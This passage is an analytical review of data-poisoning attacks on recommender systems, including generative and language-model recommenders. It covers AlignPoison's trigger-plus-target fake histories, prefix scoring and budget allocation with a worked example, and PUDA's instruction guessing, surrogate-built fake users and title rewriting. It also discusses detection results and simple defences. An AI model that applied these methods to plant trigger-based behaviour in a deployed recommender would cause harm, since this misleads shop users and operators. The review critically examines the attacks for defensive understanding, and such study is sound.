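| Fake history | Contains the trigger | Trigger directly before target | Tested |
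|---|---|---|---|
| [a, b, target] | No | No | Yes |
| [a, b, trigger, target] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| [trigger, a, b, target] | Yes | No | No |
| [a, b, target, trigger] | Yes | No | No |

If the third kind of history promoted the target nearly as well as the second, the model would mainly have learned that the two items occur together. If the third kind did much worse, the items' order and closeness would matter. The fourth kind keeps the two items adjacent but makes the trigger the item to be predicted, which would show whether direction matters.

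Some recommenders can be poisoned with fake profiles in which two items occur together, in any order. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs the target with a trigger item that is easy to promote to the intended audience, so that promoting the trigger also promotes the target. The three models it attacked all ignore order. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, with fake users equal to 0.1% of the real ones, the target reached the top 20 for 1.14% of users, while the closest rival attack got it there for none.

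In a further AlignPoison experiment, the fake histories consisted of popular items followed by the target, with no trigger deliberately added. The lift on Industrial was 9.5 points at 0.5% poison and 3.2 points at 1%. Adding the trigger just before the target raised the lift to 22.7 and 24.0 points. Because the triggers are among the most popular items, some of the histories without a deliberate trigger may still have contained the right one earlier in the sequence. The trigger's position therefore probably matters, but this hint comes only from Industrial, since the popular items alone did very little on Office and MicroLens.

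The tests also don't show that the promotion depends on the trigger. Zhang and colleagues built a second set of test histories without the trigger but don't report the lift on that set, and they acknowledge that the target's exposure may also have risen in other contexts.

### Choosing the prefix

After the warm-up, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better prefix would strengthen the attack. A fake history only helps if real customers reach a similar point. The probability that they do is

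p(prefix, then trigger) = p(prefix) · p(trigger | prefix)

The attacker can't see either probability, so AlignPoison estimates both from the victim's recommendation lists. It submits single items from the catalogue and counts how often each item appears in the returned lists. An item's exposure is its share of all appearances, and the geometric mean of the exposures of a prefix's items stands in for p(prefix). AlignPoison then submits the prefix itself and uses the trigger's rank in the returned list as a stand-in for p(trigger | prefix). If the trigger isn't on the list, AlignPoison discards the prefix.

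The score of a prefix Q is

U(Q) = φ(rank)^w · exposure(Q)^v

where φ is a function that falls as the rank gets worse, and w and v set the importance of the two parts. The score estimates how often customers will be in the right situation. It says nothing about how many fake histories the model needs before it learns to recommend the target there.

Putting the whole budget into the best prefix would teach the model only one context, so AlignPoison spreads the fake histories out. The share that goes to prefix Q is

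π(Q) = exp(U(Q)/α) / Σ exp(U(Q′)/α)

where the sum covers all the remaining prefixes. A small α concentrates the budget on the highest scores, and a large one divides it more evenly.

Suppose the trigger is a popular phone case and the attacker can afford 40 fake histories. To keep the arithmetic simple, let φ be 1/rank, set both weights to 1 and rescale the exposures so that the most exposed item has 1:

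| Prefix | Items' exposures | Geometric mean | Rank of phone case | Score | Fake histories, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, charger | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 16 |
| Speaker, lamp | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Cable, phone stand | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| Hose, kettle | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | Not on the list | Discarded | 0 |

With α at 0.1, the first prefix would get 67% of the budget instead of 40%. In the experiments on Office, the attack worked best with α at 0.5 and less well at 0.1 or at 1 and above.

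The rescaling matters because without it the budget could be split nearly evenly whatever the scores were. If 1,000 items appear about equally often in the returned lists, each has an exposure of 0.001. With both weights at 1, scores that small would make every exp(U/0.5) almost exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues don't give the weights or the function φ, but since α made a difference in their tests, they presumably rescaled the scores or chose weights that spread them out.

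### How much the prefix helped

In the main experiments, every method adds the same trigger and target and differs only in the prefix. These are the lifts:

| Dataset and share of fake histories | Random prefix | Popular items | Items that co-occur with the target | Adapted DDSP | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 19.9 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 36.7 |
| Industrial, 1% | 43.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
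| Office, 0.5% | 15.0 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 33.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens, 0.5% | 11.3 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens, 1% | 9.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison leads in all six rows, by 14 points in the first. On Office at 1%, however, it is nearly level with random prefixes, which did slightly better in the top three (25.8 against 25.7) and top five (31.5 against 29.6). Careful selection therefore seems to help most when the attacker has few fake histories, although its advantage on MicroLens was just as large at 1%.

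Random prefixes may do well because these histories share only the trigger and the target, so the model can fit them all by linking the two. If the prefixes come from a small set of popular items, the model may learn to recommend the target only when those items also appear. That could explain why popular prefixes did so much worse than random ones on Office at 1%.

The results are noisy, however. On Office, doubling the number of fake histories with popular prefixes more than halved the lift, which is hard to explain except by chance. On Industrial, the scores for popular and co-occurring prefixes are multiples of 1/75 at every cutoff. That would fit a test set of only 75 histories, where one history changes a score by 1.3 points, although the scores in the other columns don't follow this pattern. The paper gives neither the number of test histories nor the variation between runs, so a lead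 of less than a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

The adapted DDSP isn't a fair test of the original attack, which builds whole histories from a surrogate model's recommendations and promotes the target to everyone. Zhang and colleagues say their version optimises vectors, replaces each with the nearest real item and then adds the trigger and target. On Industrial, it scores exactly 0.6 points above random prefixes at the top 10, 20 and 50, for both shares of fake histories, so it may have produced little more than random prefixes there.

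A separate test on Office compared the two parts of AlignPoison's score by the lift in the top three at 0.5% poison. The lift was 16.6 points with both parts, 11.2 with the trigger's rank alone, 4.8 with exposure alone and 10.0 with random prefixes. Choosing prefixes by exposure alone was therefore worse than choosing them at random, and choosing by rank alone was only slightly better, so most of the gain over random prefixes required both parts.

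When the attack succeeded, the target often appeared near the top of the list. On Industrial at 1%, the lift in the top three was 81% of the lift in the top 50, and on MicroLens it was 87%. Beam search may contribute, because it drops any item whose first token is too improbable, which may leave fewer competitors for the items that remain. In one example, a user had chosen cutting oil, the digital angle gauge and then the digital caliper, which was the trigger. The target, a metal clamp, wasn't among the clean model's 50 candidates, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

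These results don't show that generative recommenders are easier to poison than others. AlignPoison never uses the items' codes, only the recommendation lists, which any recommender that accepts histories could return. Zhang and colleagues tested only generative recommenders, and running the same attack on SASRec would show whether generating codes makes a difference. With a different language model, Llama-3.2-1B, the lift on MicroLens at 0.5% was 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random prefixes.

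### What 1% means here

The percentages are shares of histories, and each history is probably one training example rather than one user. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 clean histories from each dataset for a plot, but their processed Industrial data appear to have only 7,694 users. If each of the 36,619 training interactions on Industrial counts as a history, 1% is about 370 fake histories and 0.5% is about 184. If each fake history came from its own account, fake users would equal 4.8% or 2.4% of the real ones, well above the 1% in most earlier experiments.

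That is about 18 or 9 fake histories for each of the 20 targets. The triggers appear at least several hundred times in the real Industrial data, so a few fake steps should change the recommendation only if real customers go on from a trigger to many different items, as in the transition-count example.

The lift also applies only to people who have just chosen the trigger. If 2% of a shop's visitors have just done so, a lift of 36.7 points puts the target in front of about 0.7% of all visitors. The tests end every history at the trigger, so they don't measure how quickly the effect fades after another click or two.

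The attack needs few queries. On MicroLens at 0.5%, the lift was 22.5 points with a budget of 100 queries, compared with 23.2 for the full set of candidate prefixes. Even 20 queries gave 18.4 points. AlignPoison doesn't need a copy of the recommender, which took hundreds of thousands of requests to make with the 2021 method. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether each trigger gets its own budget, or whether the 100 queries include the first pass through the catalogue, which would take thousands if the attacker submitted every item. The attacker also needs an interface that accepts made-up histories, a limitation they acknowledge.

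### Accuracy and detection

To check for side effects, Zhang and colleagues measured HR@10 for users' real choices on histories that didn't end with any trigger:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.5% fake | 1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Office | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MicroLens | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The fall from 0.06 to 0.04 on MicroLens is a loss of about a third, though the paper calls it minor. Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, the true loss could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. The apparent improvements on the other two datasets suggest that much of the variation is chance.

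The clean model was also less accurate than expected. Its HR@10 on Industrial was 0.08, while Kong and colleagues report 0.159 for MiniOneRec and 0.109 for SASRec. The gap may be partly due to the test set, which leaves out histories that end with a trigger here but not in their work. But the model may also be poorly trained, which might make it easier to poison.

For detection, the team used Fraudulent Action Propagation, a 2015 method that starts with a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion to others through the items they share. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real users, it caught between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, about as many as flagging 1% of all accounts at random would have caught.

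That result may reflect the detector more than the attack. The detector started from five users chosen for their activity and unusual items, and all five may have been genuine. The paper doesn't report how many fake users it caught under cruder attacks, so it's unclear whether the detector can catch any in these datasets.

A second detector measured how far each history's internal representation lay from those of clean histories. Its area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.64 to 0.71 for AlignPoison and 0.88 to 0.94 for fake histories made of popular items. But this detector received only the prefix and the trigger, without the target, which is the most suspicious part.

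An operator has simpler options. All the fake histories for one target end with the same two items, so a list of the fastest-growing transitions could expose them. Each fake history also has at most four items. Users with fewer than five interactions were removed from the Amazon data before the fake histories were added. If an operator applied the same filter afterwards, it would delete every fake account unless the attacker added more clicks.

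### Fake histories for a recommender that reads titles

PUDA, which Zhao and colleagues presented in July 2026, attacks a recommender that is a language model with 3 billion parameters. The recommender receives an instruction and a list of item titles and writes the title of the next item. The attacker doesn't know the instruction, so PUDA first uses GPT-4o to guess it from examples of real histories, combining and rewriting the best guesses until they stop improving. It then trains a smaller language model as a surrogate, using 20% of the real interactions and some of the recommender's answers.

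The surrogate helps to write the fake histories:

1. Start with a popular item.
2. List the candidates for the next position: the surrogate's top recommendations, the target items and the most popular items.
3. Add each candidate to the history in turn, convert the resulting text into a vector, and compare it with the average vector of real histories.
4. Keep the candidate that gives the closest match, and repeat until the history is as long as an average user's.

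Suppose the history so far contains only a phone. Adding a phone case gives a similarity of 0.70 to the average, adding the target earphones gives 0.68, and adding a bestselling shampoo gives 0.62, so the case comes next. The earphones are considered again at the next step.

The attack is meant to place the target beside popular items in a believable history. But step 4 rewards only resemblance to real histories, so the published procedure does not guarantee that the target will appear. The procedure also makes no random choices after the first item, so two fake users who start with the same item would have identical histories, which an operator could find with a simple search for duplicates.

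PUDA also rewrites the target item's title. For an eyebrow pencil, it changed "Water Proof" to "Waterproof, Long-Wearing" and added the pencil's weight at the end. Sellers can usually edit their own titles, so this part of the attack needs no fake accounts.

### Separating the histories from the title

There were 2% as many fake users as real ones, and they promoted the five least popular items. The table shows the percentage of users who had a target item in their top 50 recommendations. The two middle columns give averages over four rival methods of altering an item's title. The left one is for the altered titles alone, and the right one adds fake users who chose random items.

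| Dataset | No attack | Altered title only | Altered title and random fake users | PUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Goodreads | 0 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Steam | 0.084 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.164 |

PUDA's 0.093% on Beauty is only about 37 of 40,226 users, up from about 13. On Goodreads, a set of book reviews, its result is about four of 6,031 users. A rival method that just inserted punctuation into the title did equally well there without any fake users.

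Random fake users added very little to the effect of altering the target's title, and on Goodreads they slightly reduced the target's exposure for two of the four methods. The differences amount to a handful of users. At least one figure must be wrong, because PUDA's NDCG@10 on Beauty is higher than its HR@10, which is impossible.

PUDA's histories and title both change in the last column of the table, so their effects can't be separated there. Zhao and colleagues tested the histories separately in a second experiment, combining each of two rival title methods with no fake users, random fake users, fake users who chose popular items, and PUDA's fake users. PUDA's histories gave the highest exposure on all three datasets. Because the title method was held constant, that difference must come from the fake histories or from chance. The researchers plot these results without printing the values.

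They also varied the number of fake users. Exposure rose with that number on every dataset, so the fake histories contribute something, but exposure was above zero even with no fake users. On Goodreads, the clean model never put a target in the top 50, so the exposure with no fake users presumably came from the new title. The main results don't include PUDA's histories with the original title, which would have measured the effect of the histories alone.

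Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *VENOMREC* that fake interactions have little targeted effect on recommenders that use both item descriptions and pictures, because the interactions don't directly change how the model represents an item. Their attack instead alters an item's text and image together.
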